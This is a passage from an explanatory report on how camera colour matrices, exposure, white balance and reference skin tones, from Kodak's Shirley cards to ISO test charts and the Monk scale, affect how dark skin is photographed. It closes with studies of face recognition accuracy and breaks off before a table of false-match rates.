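The trade-off is easiest to see in a single channel, where the matrix shrinks to one gain, g. Suppose the blue channel should read 50 for a grey card, 30 for light skin and 10 for dark skin, but the raw readings are 50, 33 and 9.5. (The numbers are invented.) Writing t for the target and r for the raw reading, the best gain is

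g = Σ w t r / Σ w r²

With equal weights, g = (2500 + 990 + 95) / (2500 + 1089 + 90.25) = 0.974. The table shows the errors that remain under this and other choices.

| What counts most | Gain | Error in grey | Error in light skin | Error in dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.974 | −1.3 | +2.2 | −0.7 |
| Light skin, tenfold | 0.927 | −3.7 | +0.6 | −1.2 |
| Dark skin, tenfold | 0.989 | −0.6 | +2.6 | −0.6 |
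| Dark skin, a hundredfold | 1.030 | +1.5 | +4.0 | −0.2 |
| Grey exact | 1.000 | 0 | +3.0 | −0.5 |

Giving light skin ten times the weight nearly removes its error, but the grey card loses 3.7 units of blue and turns yellowish. If red and green stay at 50 and the picture appears on a standard screen, the card's colour shifts by about 3 CIELAB units, roughly the point where people start to notice a difference. The error in dark skin also grows. Favouring dark skin instead makes the grey card slightly blue and almost doubles the error in light skin.

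Dark skin also needs a far larger weight to bring the gain close to the value that suits it best. Its ideal gain is 10/9.5, or 1.053, while grey's is 1 and light skin's is 0.909. The formula averages these three gains, with each patch's share proportional to w r². With equal weights, the shares are therefore 68% for grey, 30% for light skin and 2% for dark skin. Multiplying dark skin's weight by ten raises the gain only from 0.974 to 0.989.

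This is a general weakness of squared error in linear light. In the first row of the table, dark skin has the smallest error in units but the largest as a percentage, at 7.4%. People are also more sensitive to errors in dark colours. One extra unit of light changes CIELAB lightness nearly three times as much at 10 units as at 50. Even if an engineer weights all the patches equally, the darkest ones will have little influence on the result.

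There are better ways to measure the error. Raspberry Pi's tool uses least squares only for a first guess and then minimises the error in CIELAB. Funt and Bastani (2012) minimise the angle between the predicted and correct colours, regardless of brightness, so a dark patch counts as much as a bright one.

The invented readings exaggerate the trade-off between light and dark skin, because one is too high and the other too low. The reference values in Raspberry Pi's file, converted to linear light, suggest that the ColorChecker's two skin patches are more alike than those readings imply.

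| Patch | Red | Green | Blue | Overall light reflected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 57.1% | 29.2% | 22.0% | 35% |
| Dark skin | 17.5% | 8.2% | 5.6% | 10% |

The dark patch is 3.3 to 3.9 times weaker than the light one in every channel, so it is roughly a dimmer version of the same colour. A matrix that is exact for one colour is also exact for dimmer versions of it. A matrix tuned to light skin should therefore be fairly accurate for dark skin too, and most of the added error should be in colours unlike either. Two patches of paint are weak evidence about all human skin, but they fit the narrow range of average hues that Lu and colleagues measured. The shortage of light is probably a bigger disadvantage for dark skin in a photograph than the choice of matrix.

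### Why a gain can't replace light

Suppose a white surface sends 10,000 photons, the smallest units of light, to each pixel. The light skin patch sends about 3,500 and the dark one about 1,000. Photons arrive at random, so the count varies from pixel to pixel by about its square root. Dividing each count by this variation gives a *signal-to-noise ratio* of about 59 for the light patch and 32 for the dark one. The light patch sends 3.5 times as much light as the dark one, and its signal-to-noise ratio is about 1.9 times as high.

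Multiplying the dark patch by 3.5 raises its signal to 3,500, but also raises its noise from 32 to 111, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays at 32. No channel gain or matrix applied later can restore what the sensor didn't record. The calculation assumes that most of the noise comes from randomness in the light. Electronic noise doesn't shrink with the signal, so it widens the gap. For the average African and Caucasian skin in Lu and colleagues' data, the gap is somewhat narrower, a factor of about 1.6.

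Warm light weakens the blue signal further. For a white surface under a standard household bulb, Rowlands gives raw readings of 0.89 in red, 1 in green and 0.40 in blue from one Nikon camera. White balance must then multiply the blue signal and its noise by about 2.5. Dark skin reflects less in blue than in any other channel, so white balance amplifies its weakest signal the most.

More light helps, but lengthening the exposure 3.5 times raises the light skin patch from 35% of the sensor's range to more than 100%, so it clips. When a light-skinned and a dark-skinned person stand side by side, one exposure can't give both the same quality. Wueller and colleagues similarly say that test charts especially need dark skin tones because cameras have trouble at low light levels.

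### When the balance changes with exposure

*Colour crossover* is a separate fault, in which the colour balance is right at one exposure and wrong at another. It arises when the three channels follow different curves. Suppose red and green respond in proportion to the light, but the blue channel has slightly more contrast, so that

blue output = 50 × (blue input / 50)^1.1

An input of 50 still gives 50, and a well-lit grey card looks grey. An input of 30 gives 28.5, which is 5% too low, and an input of 10 gives 8.5, which is 15% too low. Light skin comes out slightly yellow and dark skin much yellower. The grey card would also look much yellower in deep shade. A gain of 1.18 would correct the darkest tones, but it would raise the well-lit card to almost 59 and turn it blue.

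This was mainly a problem for film, since a digital sensor responds almost in proportion to the light and a matrix keeps those proportions. Corrections that also use the squares of the channel values are more accurate on a colour chart, but they can bring the problem back. Doubling the light doubles the plain terms and quadruples the squared ones, so the result depends on exposure. Mackiewicz, Andersen and Finlayson (2016), in *Method for hue plane preserving color correction*, warn that such formulas can shift hues. A correction tuned on well-lit faces might therefore fail on the same faces in shadow.

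### Correcting part of the picture

Some camera users don't need a compromise because they care only about skin. *Region-Specific Calibration Achieves Excellent Inter-Device Reliability for Smartphone Dermatology* (2025) fits its matrices only to regions of Korean faces, so that phone and tablet pictures agree with those from a better camera. The matrices could distort other colours, such as the green of grass, without harming a skin examination. They could also be wrong for skin unlike that of the people photographed.

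For ordinary pictures, Mackiewicz and colleagues divide colours into ranges of hue and give each range its own matrix. Neighbouring matrices must agree where their ranges meet, to avoid visible seams, and all must reproduce white exactly. With three ranges, the engineer can choose nine numbers freely, as many as in a single unconstrained matrix, and each further range adds three. The engineer could then improve skin tones with much less effect on grass or sky. But light and dark skin have similar hues, so they would mostly share a matrix with each other and with wood, brick and anything else of that hue.

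*Local tone mapping* adjusts each area of a picture separately, so it can brighten a dark area without brightening the rest. It could brighten a face in front of a bright window while keeping the view outside. It also amplifies noise in the areas it brightens and can make a picture look artificial. Bhutani (2026), in *Camera Looks may finally fix the biggest sin of Google Pixel cameras*, complains that Google's aggressive processing often makes pictures look flat, with unnaturally light shadows. That is one reviewer's taste, but flatness and light shadows are real side effects of evening out light and dark.

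Taking several exposures is the only one of these remedies that collects more light. Averaging four equal frames halves the random noise, which is slightly more of a reduction than the dark skin patch needs to match the light patch in a single frame. No frame has to be so bright that the lighter face clips. However, the camera must align the frames, and a person who moves between them may look blurred.

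### Finding the colour of the light from a face

A camera can also use skin to set the white balance of the whole picture. This relies on people's skin colours being similar enough for an odd-looking face to reveal an odd-coloured light. *Color constancy using faces* (Bianco and Schettini, 2012) describes a method that finds the faces, picks out the skin, and looks for the change of light that would bring its colours into the expected range. The method in their *Adaptive color constancy using faces* (2014) estimates the light on each face separately. Depending on the estimates, the software applies either one correction to the whole picture or a correction that varies across it. The varying correction suits a group in which one person sits under a lamp and another beside a window.

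*Color Constancy with Faces* provides some independent support for the idea. It describes pairs of photographs of people, one with a grey card in the scene and one without, and reports that the colour of the face is closely related to the colour of the light.

A reddish face in white light and a paler face in reddish light can produce the same pixel. *Towards Racially Unbiased Skin Tone Estimation via Scene Disambiguation* (Feng, 2022) notes that nobody can tell the two apart from the pixel's values without further information. An assumption about skin has to supply that information, and the result depends on whose skin the assumption is based on.

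Red is 2.6 times as strong as blue in the ColorChecker's light skin patch and 3.1 times as strong in the dark one. Suppose a camera corrects its colours so that every face has the light patch's ratio. If it photographs a face that matches the dark patch in white light, it will raise blue by about 20% relative to red, as if the light were too warm. The face will look less warm than it is, and a grey card beside it will turn blue. Bianco and Schettini's method is less crude because it allows a range of skin colours, but if that range covers both patches, the camera can't distinguish lights whose red-to-blue ratios differ by less than about 20%.

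*Synthesizing Normalized Faces from Facial Identity Features* (2017) goes further and describes a flesh-tone balance in the strict sense. Its software generates a standardised picture of the person, compares the average colour in the middle of the face in both pictures, and shifts the original's colour channels until the averages match. The paper says this balances the face "regardless of the effect on the other regions". The aim is consistency, and different photographs of the same person come out more alike. This method is much closer to the popular story about skin and grey than anything in the film manufacturers' records.

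### Google's Real Tone

Google introduced Real Tone, a set of changes to its phone cameras and photo software, with the Pixel 6 in 2021. Koenigsberger (2021), the company's head of image equity, acknowledged in *Image equity* that Google had struggled with skin tone, and gave over-brightened and unnaturally desaturated skin as examples of bias in imaging tools. Photographers and film-makers known for their pictures of people of colour advised the engineers, and Google added many more portraits of people of colour to the images used to train its camera software.

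The improved automatic white balance was the only one of the main changes to the camera that directly concerned colour balance. The others made the software better at finding faces, adjusted the exposure so that people look neither darker nor lighter than they are, reduced blur in dim light, and corrected for stray light inside the camera.

Colour balance alone wouldn't have been enough, because it can't correct for stray light. If stray light adds three percentage points to every channel, the ratio of red to blue falls from 2.6 to 2.4 in the light skin patch, but from 3.1 to 2.4 in the dark one. The dark patch loses far more of its colour, which agrees with Google's observation that stray light washes out darker skin more. The camera has to subtract the added light, which a channel gain can't do because it only multiplies.

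The evidence that Real Tone worked is encouraging but weak. Google's advisers, who had helped to tune the Pixel 6, rated it best for people of colour in a survey of leading phones. In one comparison by ABC7 News' *Image equity*, two people preferred the Pixel 6 to an iPhone and a Samsung phone. Koenigsberger told the station that the result was the "sum total" of the improvements. Neither account measures them separately, so it is unclear how much of the preference came from better colour and how much from better exposure.

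## Whose skin served as the reference, from Shirley cards to ISO charts

A *reference skin* is the person, card or colour patch that engineers use to check how skin looks. Google changed its reference skin when it added portraits of people of colour to the images behind its camera software. Earlier makers of colour systems had mostly used white people. Apollo's *Colour saturation* reviews a history in which Dootson argues that skin was the benchmark for every new colour process from the synthetic pigments of the 1850s onwards, and that the skin was nearly always white.

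The skin tone used as a reference can affect a photographic system both when engineers photograph models to judge a new film and when a laboratory or studio sets up its equipment. Kodak's Shirley card, the best-known example, was used to set up equipment, but many of the claims about it concern the film.

### How a card set a printer

The price of Kodak's colour film included processing and printing until the US government ended this practice in 1954. Independent laboratories then needed a printer small enough for their premises. Ray DeMoulin, who ran Kodak's photo technology division at the time, told NPR's *How Kodak's Shirley Cards Set Photography's Skin-Tone Standard* (2014) that his team developed one, the S5, and sent out a kit with it. The kit held colour prints of a studio model called Shirley Page, plus negatives from which the laboratory could make the same print.

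A technician made a print and compared it with Kodak's. According to Wessling, in *The “Shirley Card” Legacy*, the technician adjusted the printer's filters until the two looked alike, then started printing customers' pictures. Other models succeeded Page, but the cards were still called Shirley cards. The early models were all white, and their cards were often labeled "normal".

DeMoulin directed this work, so he is a strong witness to how the kit came about. Kodak's description of its control picture, which shows a fair-skinned model beside a grey scale, supports the claim that the reference skin was fair. Smaller details are less certain. Most popular accounts rely on the research of Lorna Roth, a communications scholar at Concordia University in Montreal who interviewed Kodak staff. In Revista ZUM's *A Matter of Skin* (2016), she dates the first model to the 1940s.

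A printer that matched Kodak's print in every tone would print anyone's negative as Kodak intended, whatever Page's complexion. But technicians could correct only the errors they noticed. Suppose colour crossover makes a printer's blue 5% too weak in light skin and 15% too weak in dark skin. Raising blue by 5% makes the white model look right but leaves dark skin with about 10% too little blue, an error the technician can't detect from the model's face.

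The grey scale beside her could have revealed the fault to a technician who checked its darkest steps, which would have looked yellow. Jersson Garcia, who works at a Hollywood laboratory, described a simpler rule to NPR: "If Shirley looked good, everything else was OK."

Labs also set up their printers without regard to what was in a customer's negative. Everard Williams Jr., who worked at a one-hour lab in the 1980s, told 99% Invisible's *Shirley Cards* that the job was about getting pictures out while people queued at the door. According to the programme, most such shops didn't adjust the settings for individual customers. Expensive printers could make those adjustments, and Wessling describes a Bristol studio that tuned the colour of each picture separately, without Shirley cards.

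Roth's interest began in 1995, when a friend who traded in industrial machines complained that his Kodak equipment made dark skin look muddy or ashen whatever settings he tried. He said none of the documentation mentioned that skin tones differ. Revista ZUM doesn't name the friend, but anyone with a copy of Kodak's published manuals can check his claim about them.

### Live models and a camera with two memories

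Television had a live equivalent of the Shirley card. Jan Kasoff, a former NBC camera operator, told Roth that a good video engineer would balance the cameras on grey scales and colour cards, then have a "colour girl" stand in front of them. The operators made their final adjustments based on her skin, and she "was always white". This is first-hand testimony from one American network, and it matches Harrop's description of Canadian crews, who also started with grey and finished with a face.

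Film laboratories used "China girls", women whose pictures appeared on the strip at the start of a reel, which audiences almost never saw. Revista ZUM dates their use from the late 1920s to the early 1990s and suggests that the name refers to porcelain rather than ethnicity.

A single reference causes the most trouble when one shot contains people with very different skin tones. According to Roth, American broadcasters found that the actress Whoopi Goldberg and the interviewer Barbara Walters needed completely different colour settings. For a while each had her own camera, and the control room merged the pictures. In the early 1990s, a team at the Dutch company Philips built a prototype camera that stored two skin standards, one for darker skin and one for lighter.

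The Philips prototype is an early case of engineers replacing one standard for everyone with a separate target for each range of skin tones. Its two targets applied to the picture, however, and both were meant to make each woman look right. Roth gives no measurements of how well the prototype worked.

### Chocolate, furniture and a dark horse

The most repeated part of the Kodak story is about its film. In the 1950s, according to Roth, Kodak took school graduation pictures in its home city of Rochester, New York. In pictures of dark-skinned and light-skinned children together, the darker children's features disappeared and the lighter children were overexposed. Individual portraits were much better because the photographer could compensate for each child. Parents complained and Kodak discussed the problem, but it changed its film for other reasons.

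Kodak executives told Roth that two large business customers prompted the change in the 1960s and 1970s. A chocolate company couldn't get pictures that distinguished milk chocolate from dark, and furniture makers couldn't get accurate wood grains and stains. Earl Kage, who had managed Kodak's research studios, told her that black skin was never "addressed as a serious problem that I knew of at the time". Some retellings omit "that I knew of", which makes Kage seem to speak for the whole company rather than only for what he knew.

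Other details have also become more dramatic in later accounts. 99% Invisible says that Kodak was about to lose both clients, and *How 20th Century Camera Film Captured a Snapshot of American Bias* (Ramirez, 2020) says the two industries protested that the film discriminated against dark hues. Roth's essay says only that they complained, and it also attributes commercial motives to Kodak, such as competing with Fuji in Japan and selling to the rest of the world. All three accounts rely on managers' recollections from decades later, and none cites a customer letter or a test report.

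The Rochester laboratory under Richard Wien produced two new films. The first, a professional portrait film from the early 1980s, had to hold detail in a white wedding dress and a black dinner jacket in the same picture. The second was Gold Max, a 1990s consumer film that Wien described in 1997 as able to photograph the details of "a dark horse in low light". Roth wrote that she suspected this phrase was code for dark skin. Ramirez instead writes that Kodak used the phrase to announce Kodak Gold, a 1980s film, and presents the coded meaning as fact.

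Her suspicion may be right, but Kodak didn't always avoid the subject of race in its advertising. An advertisement by Kodak (1987) for Kodacolor VR-G film celebrated Black history under the slogan "The Color of Life", so the company was openly courting Black customers about a decade before Wien's remark.

White women had been the standard reference for about forty years when Kodak introduced multiracial reference cards in the mid-1990s. Roth dates two cards to 1996 and 1997. Each showed an African, a Caucasian and an Asian woman, all "rather pale", and laboratories were slow to give up the old cards. But *Validation of Skin Tone Test Charts with Real Human Data* (Borek, Limbocker and Monk, 2026) dates the first multiracial card to 1995.

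Some of the other evidence is weak. NPR repeats a well-known story that the director Jean-Luc Godard refused to use Kodak film in Mozambique in 1978 because he considered it racist, but it gives no source, and his opinion wouldn't establish how the film performed. Ramirez cites two London photographers, Adam Broomberg and Oliver Chanarin, who tested old colour film in 2015 and found that it couldn't record a wide range of exposure. Film deteriorates with age, though, so decades-old stock is a poor guide to how it performed when fresh.

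### Did the card shape the film?

In *A Whole Technology of Dyeing*, Winston (1985) extended the argument from the card to the chemistry of colour film, which he held embodied a preferred whiteness. His approach had a background in film theory. In *The worlding of light and air*, Henning (2019) explains that critics after 1968 had argued that ideology shapes cinema's technical equipment as well as its use.

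The Shirley card could make a printer favour light skin, but it couldn't change the emulsion. Kodak's chemists had fixed the film's sensitivities, dyes and range of tones long before a technician compared two prints of Shirley Page. Photographers raise this objection in a forum thread, *White skin bias in old stock film*. One of them, a working cinematographer, argues that if film were biased by race, he would have stocked separate films for white and Black subjects. He blames bad exposure, development and printing instead.

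Others in the thread blame the photographic paper. One contributor recalled a picture of violin students in which exposing for the fairest child left the darkest child's face invisible except for the teeth. Another replied that the negative had probably recorded both faces, but the paper can't show as wide a range of brightness as the negative. A careful printer could have lightened one face and darkened the other by hand, but this was impractical in a high-volume laboratory.

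Some arithmetic supports these doubts. Photographers measure light in *stops*, each a doubling. In Lu and colleagues' data, the average Caucasian skin reflects 2.6 times as much light as the average African skin, a difference of about 1.4 stops. The ColorChecker's white patch reflects 29 times as much light as its black patch, a difference of almost five stops. A print that could show the whole grey scale could therefore show both average skin tones. But some people are much darker or lighter than average, and harsh light adds deep shadows to any face. If a face is already near the dark end of the print's range, little of that range is left to show those shadows.

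When film has a narrow range, the photographer's exposure setting determines which faces lose detail. Ibarionex Perello, who attended a Catholic school in Los Angeles in the 1970s, told 99% Invisible that the school photographer probably took one light reading and used it for every child. A reader's comment on 99% Invisible adds that makers designed camera meters around a neutral grey, which suits ordinary scenes and has nothing to do with race. Both explanations account for dark faces coming out badly without any bias in the film.

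Roth replies that the film was also a matter of choice. In a 2009 paper that Priceonomics quotes, she writes that emulsions "could have been designed initially with more sensitivity" to yellow, brown and reddish skin, if the designers had recognised the need. MacAdam complained that chemistry and mistaken teaching had given film the wrong sensitivities. His complaint supports part of her argument, since it confirms that designers had alternatives, but it doesn't show that they chose among them with white skin in mind.

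Reference skin may have influenced film chemistry through the models in Kodak's product tests. If engineers adjust an emulsion until test portraits look good, the sitters influence the film even without a Shirley card. Jim Lyon, who joined Kodak's research laboratories in the 1970s, told NPR that he "started incorporating black models pretty heavily in our testing" to make a better film. This implies that earlier tests had used fewer Black models, or none.

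A contributor to the forum thread who says he worked in Kodak research remembers it differently. He says test pictures included up to three skin types at once, so that a single printer setting would suit them all, and that the research staff of the 1960s and 1970s included quite a few African Americans. As proof he posted a test picture with the faces hidden, but another reader complained that all three women seemed to have much the same skin tone. The contributor also mentioned shooting the scene on Portra, which Kodak introduced only in 1998, so the picture isn't evidence of what the company did in the 1960s.

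The evidence of bias is therefore much stronger for the reference cards than for the film chemistry. Named witnesses and Kodak's own material show that laboratories set their printers by white models. Managers' recollections suggest that the films of the 1950s and 1960s separated dark browns poorly, and Lyon's account suggests one reason why nobody noticed sooner. But none of these accounts compares the emulsions' measured response to light and dark skin before and after the changes, which would be necessary to establish that the emulsions themselves favoured white skin.

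Roth sees the same lack of imagination in digital products. She mentions a 2009 Hewlett-Packard webcam that tracked light-skinned faces but not dark-skinned ones, and a Nikon camera that kept asking Asian customers whether someone had blinked. She blames the choice of test subjects. That is plausible, but she infers it from how the products failed, not from the companies' records.

### Two patches from 1976

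Camera engineers rarely use Shirley cards now, but they do use the ColorChecker, which has one medium-light and one medium-dark skin patch. Its designers, McCamy, Marcus and Davidson, chose these tones to test both ends of the tone curve, but also for a physical reason. In their paper, on Munsell Color's site, they argue that the lightest skin a camera sees is practically white, often because of talcum powder, and the darkest is practically black. Skin at either extreme doesn't much change the mixture of wavelengths in the light, so the characteristic spectrum of skin shows up more clearly in the tones between.

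They modelled the light skin patch on a published average for light skin, but the dark one on measurements of a single human arm. They mixed the paint to match skin as a typical colour film would record it, since no paint could match skin exactly at every wavelength.

The patches are nevertheless fairly representative. Their L\* lightness values are about 66 and 38, close to the averages of 63.5 and 39.6 for the lightest and darkest groups in Lu and colleagues' data. But a camera could do well on both patches and still fail on people whose skin is darker than the dark patch.

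The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) still relies heavily on these patches. A group that has advised ISO's photography committee on skin tones since 2023, and includes Wueller and colleagues, found eight committee documents that represent skin. The four on cameras and archiving typically use only the two ColorChecker patches. Of the four on prints, one uses the same two patches, two add a darker brown, and one has six light browns and no dark ones. A separate standard on the layout of test prints doesn't mention skin.

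The American standard TM-30, used to measure how well a lamp renders colours, has a similar problem. Two of its 99 colour samples are labelled as skin, with lightness (L\*) values of 67 and 52, so neither resembles dark skin. *A Colorimetric Analysis of Skin-Tone Sampling Density* (2026) compares all 99 samples with 100 measured skin spectra. Very dark skin was on average 8.0 units from the nearest sample, compared with 4.1 for very light skin.

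The paper states that distance doesn't measure how well a lamp renders anyone's face, and TM-30 was not meant as a test of skin. But an engineer who checks only the samples labelled "skin" will learn least about how the lamp renders the darkest skin.

### Why the ISO group set aside the Monk scale

Replacing the two patches is difficult because a test chart has room for only a few skin tones. Each patch must also reflect much the same mixture of wavelengths as real skin, because most cameras fail the Luther condition and so can record different colors for surfaces that look identical to the eye.

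The group first considered the Monk scale, a set of ten skin tones that the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk developed for use in machine learning. The scale has a manageable number of steps and covers a wide range. The table gives the lightness values that Wueller and colleagues list, with hue angles calculated from their a\* and b\* values.

| Monk tone | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
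| L\* | 94 | 92 | 93 | 88 | 78 | 55 | 42 | 31 | 21 | 15 |
| Hue angle | 75° | 74° | 89° | 89° | 81° | 74° | 59° | 49° | 66° | 67° |

The three lightest tones have an L\* above 90, which is too light for a photographic print because the paper itself is usually darker. The researchers also found the tones much yellower than real skin, without the red that blood contributes. Hue angles support this for the lighter half of the scale, where the first six tones range from 74° to 89°, while group averages for real skin lie between 53° and 62°. Only tones of medium lightness matched measured skin spectra.

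The Monk scale can still serve its original purpose. A person choosing the tone closest to a face needs ten steps that are easy to tell apart, and these don't have to be samples of real skin. The scale's colours are meant for a computer monitor with a bluish white, and the group suspects that they needed extra warmth to look natural there.

The group turned instead to the Pantone SkinTone Guide, a fan of 138 printed colours. Many of these match measured skin very closely across the spectrum, so they should still match when the light changes. Because 138 colours are far too many for a chart, the group planned to choose a small, varied set.

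Its recommendations haven't yet become a published ISO document. A planned technical report will offer information on choosing skin tones for camera tests. The formal project began on 9 December 2025, according to the German standards body's project record, DIN's *Digital imaging*. ISO's catalogue page, *Digital imaging*, lists the report as a draft in the approval stage, which it reached on 19 March 2026 according to ISO's Serbian member body. The eight existing documents won't change automatically, because the committee will consider the recommendations when each one comes up for review.

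### Printing a whole face

Even a perfect set of color patches can't test how a phone sets exposure when it detects a face, because a flat patch doesn't trigger face detection. Engineers can test with real people, but they can't easily repeat the test a year later with the same faces in the same condition.

Borek and colleagues therefore tested life-size prints of faces. Monk helped them choose ten people who roughly span his scale. The team photographed each person under 12 combinations of light brightness and colour, printed one picture of each person, and photographed the prints in the same places. This avoids the ISO group's objection to the Monk colours, because the scale only guides the choice of people and the colours in the prints come from their skin.

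The team compared each face with its print using CIEDE2000, a refined version of the CIELAB colour difference. On this scale, 1 is about the smallest difference people notice, and anything above 5 is clearly visible. Most average differences for the raw pictures were below 5. In the camera's finished pictures, the three darkest tones had larger errors in most kinds of light, and errors for the four darkest grew as exposure increased. On one patch at the edge of a dark face, the difference reached 11.7. The print was visibly paler and less colourful than the real skin.

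Much of the error comes from the printing. Inks on matt paper can't produce colours that are both very dark and very saturated, and the paper scatters light. Flat prints also don't catch shadows as a head does. As a result, the new reference is least accurate for some of the people the old ones left out. The study had only one person for each tone, so some errors might come from that person's face or print. One author works on the scale and the other two work at Imatest, which develops such charts, so an independent test would be useful.

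The study also shows how hard it is to avoid relying on the 1976 patches. To remove small differences in lighting, Borek and colleagues corrected every picture with a colour matrix fitted to a ColorChecker in the scene. They gave the most weight to its two skin patches, less to the greys and least to the other colours.

### What the scales measure

Dermatologists, survey researchers and cosmetics firms also need to describe skin, though not to build test charts. Each group has produced a scale for its own purpose, and a scale that works well for one purpose may be misleading for another. Most of the details below come from Wueller and colleagues.

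| Scale | What it records | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick | How easily skin burns or tans, in 6 types | Estimating the response to ultraviolet light |
| Monk | The closest of 10 tones | Machine learning |
| PERLA | The closest of 11 colours taken from internet photographs | Surveys on race and ethnicity in Latin America |
| L'Oréal | The closest of 66 colours | Matching cosmetics to skin |
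| Pantone SkinTone | The closest of 138 printed colours | Representing skin in print |
| Individual typology angle | Measured lightness and yellowness | Describing pigmentation |

The Fitzpatrick scale classifies skin by how it reacts to the sun, and it is the scale most often used for something it wasn't designed to do. The American dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick created it in 1975 with four types, and two darker ones followed in 1988. Researchers have since used it to sort faces for machine learning, but a photograph doesn't show how a person's skin reacts to the sun, so whoever labels it has to guess the type from colour. Wueller and colleagues also report that the scale is skewed towards lighter skin, which is more sensitive to ultraviolet light, and that Monk developed his own scale to correct this.

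The individual typology angle needs no human judge. It combines L\* and b\*:

ITA = arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*)

A higher angle means lighter skin. The group averages in Lu and colleagues' data give about 38° for Japanese skin, 37° for Caucasian skin, 9° for Pakistani skin and −36° for African skin.

The formula leaves out a\*, so it ignores redness, and the effect of yellowness depends on L\*. Yellower skin gets a lower angle and counts as darker when L\* is above 50, but gets a higher angle and counts as lighter when L\* is below 50. At exactly 50, yellowness makes no difference. The angle is a convenient summary of pigmentation, but it doesn't fully describe a colour. *A Colorimetric Analysis* sorted its spectra by L\* alone because its question was specifically about lightness.

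### Reading skin tone from a photograph

The accuracy of a measured skin-tone scale depends on how the skin was measured. Borek and colleagues pressed a spectrophotometer against each person's cheek, forehead and forearm. The instrument supplies its own light and shuts out the room's, whereas the colors in a photograph depend on the lighting and the camera's settings as well as the skin.

Exposure errors can greatly change the typology angle. Suppose a camera photographs someone with average Caucasian skin but receives half the light it should. This halves all three channels, so L\* drops from 61 to 45 and b\* from 14.7 to 11.7. The angle falls from 37° to −22°, far below the Pakistani average. If the camera receives twice the proper light from someone with average African skin, the angle rises from −36° to 13°. The first person then appears much darker than the second.

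This calculation assumes that the camera does not try to correct the exposure. Real cameras do, but when they set it by the face, they can create the opposite problem by brightening dark faces and darkening light ones, which makes everyone's readings more alike. A ColorChecker in the scene would let a researcher undo most of either effect, but passport and police photographs seldom include one.

A researcher who sorts photographs by apparent skin tone can put some badly lit light-skinned people in the dark-skinned group. If a face recogniser then fails on those photographs, the researcher may blame skin tone for an error that the lighting caused.

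## How exposure and colour affect face recognition

Bad light can mislead a researcher about someone's skin tone and cause a recogniser to make mistakes. A person looking at a portrait wants the skin to look right, but a recogniser relies on details that differ between people and stay much the same across photographs of the same person. A photograph may still show those details well when the skin colour is wrong.

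### Recognition without colour

In *What's color got to do with it?*, Bhatta, Mery and colleagues (2023) tested how much face recognition depends on colour by scoring the same pairs of photographs in colour and in grey. The photographs came from MORPH, a collection of about 127,000 mugshots of African-American and Caucasian men and women. They tested a commercial matcher and a neural network built with ArcFace, a common training method for face recognition. Although the network was trained on colour pictures, its grey scores were no lower overall and had a correlation of about 0.97 with its colour scores. For the commercial matcher, the correlation was about 0.96. Removing the colour didn't consistently raise or lower the scores of any of the four groups.

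They also trained networks from scratch on 3.9 million photographs, in colour or in grey, and tested them all on mostly colour photographs. The table gives the average accuracy on five standard tests.

| Network | Trained in colour | Trained in grey |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 96.38% | 96.13% |
| 50 layers | 97.28% | 97.19% |
| 101 layers | 97.45% | 97.48% |

Only the smallest network did significantly worse after training on greyscale images. On two harder tests with lower-quality images, the largest network again did not do measurably worse when trained with ArcFace, but its score fell by up to 0.35 percentage points with another training method, AdaFace.

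The networks seem to discard most of the colour in their first layer, the only one that handles the red, green and blue channels directly. This layer normally has 64 small filters. In a trained 50-layer network, about a third of them did nothing, and most of the others treated the three channels alike. When Bhatta and colleagues gave the network only one filter, it learned to turn the picture grey, and the average accuracy was 97.25%, compared with 97.28% with all 64.

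A likely reason is that skin colour in a photograph is a poor guide to who the person is. Bhatta and colleagues took ten photographs each of 200 people from the training data and averaged the skin colour in each. For each photograph, they checked whether the one with the closest average colour showed the same person. As they included more people, the results approached chance.

They suggest that factors beyond skin tone may explain why accuracy differs between groups, but their experiment supports this only for hue. Dark skin is still dark in a grey picture, so brightness could matter as much as it does in a colour one.

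The usual formula for turning a finished picture grey shows how differently the two kinds of error behave:

grey = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

Under a warm lamp, a camera recorded the cheek as 0.40 red, 0.20 green and 0.07 blue. With the textbook tone curve, its grey value on a scale from 0 to 255 is 129 after white balance and 131 without it. Halving the light lowers the grey value to 94. An error in the green channel would change the grey value more than the warm lamp does, but for a matcher that works mostly from grey values, an orange face should be a much smaller problem than a dim one.

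Some other kinds of vision software are more sensitive to wrong colours than face matching is. In *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, Afifi and Brown (2019) simulated white-balance errors by making ten versions of each test picture in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The accuracy of six well-known networks fell by 10 to 11 percentage points. Two networks that label every pixel of a scene lost about 2.5 points. One of the six, ResNet-50, has the same basic design as the 50-layer face matcher, so the design alone can't explain why face matching is less sensitive.

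The training pictures may explain some of it. Afifi and Brown point out that people discard badly coloured photographs, so the online collections used to train networks contain few of them. But face matchers train on pictures in which the same person's skin varies a great deal in colour.

Neither experiment tested a matcher on miscoloured faces. Unlike converting a picture to grey, a faulty white balance adds misleading colour, which might affect the few filters that respond to colour. The effect is probably small, but it would be easy enough to test.

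Recent studies of how cameras render skin tend to measure colour without testing face recognition. Two examples are *True to Tone?* (2026) and *Region-Specific Calibration Achieves Excellent Inter-Device Reliability for Smartphone Dermatology*. The first reports larger colour errors for darker skin when software turns photographs into virtual humans. The second compares pictures of the same 965 Korean faces from three devices. Average lightness (L\*) was 64.9 on a good camera, 60.6 on a phone and 53.2 on a tablet. The phone and tablet also recorded much less vivid skin, but their a\* and b\* values are closer than the good camera's to those that Lu and colleagues measured on Japanese and Chinese skin.

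The difference in lightness probably matters more for a matcher. The tablet's average lightness corresponds to over a third less light than the camera's. A mismatch of that size could easily occur when a checkpoint compares a live picture from one device with a stored picture from another.

### Exposure and false matches

Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, measured the brightness of the skin in the MORPH photographs. Software outlined each face, and they averaged the grey values of the skin on a scale from 0 to 255. They left out the eyes, the eyebrows, the nose and everything below it, where a beard would lower the reading. The averages were 139 for African-American men, 144 for African-American women, 188 for Caucasian men and 191 for Caucasian women.

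They then measured how often two matchers wrongly matched two different people from the same group. For each matcher, they used one threshold for everyone, which gave about 10 false matches per 100,000 comparisons between Caucasian men. The table shows false matches per 100,000 comparisons. "Middle" means both pictures were in the middle 70% of all photographs for brightness. "Extreme" means both were in the darkest 5%, for African Americans, or the brightest 5%, for Caucasians.

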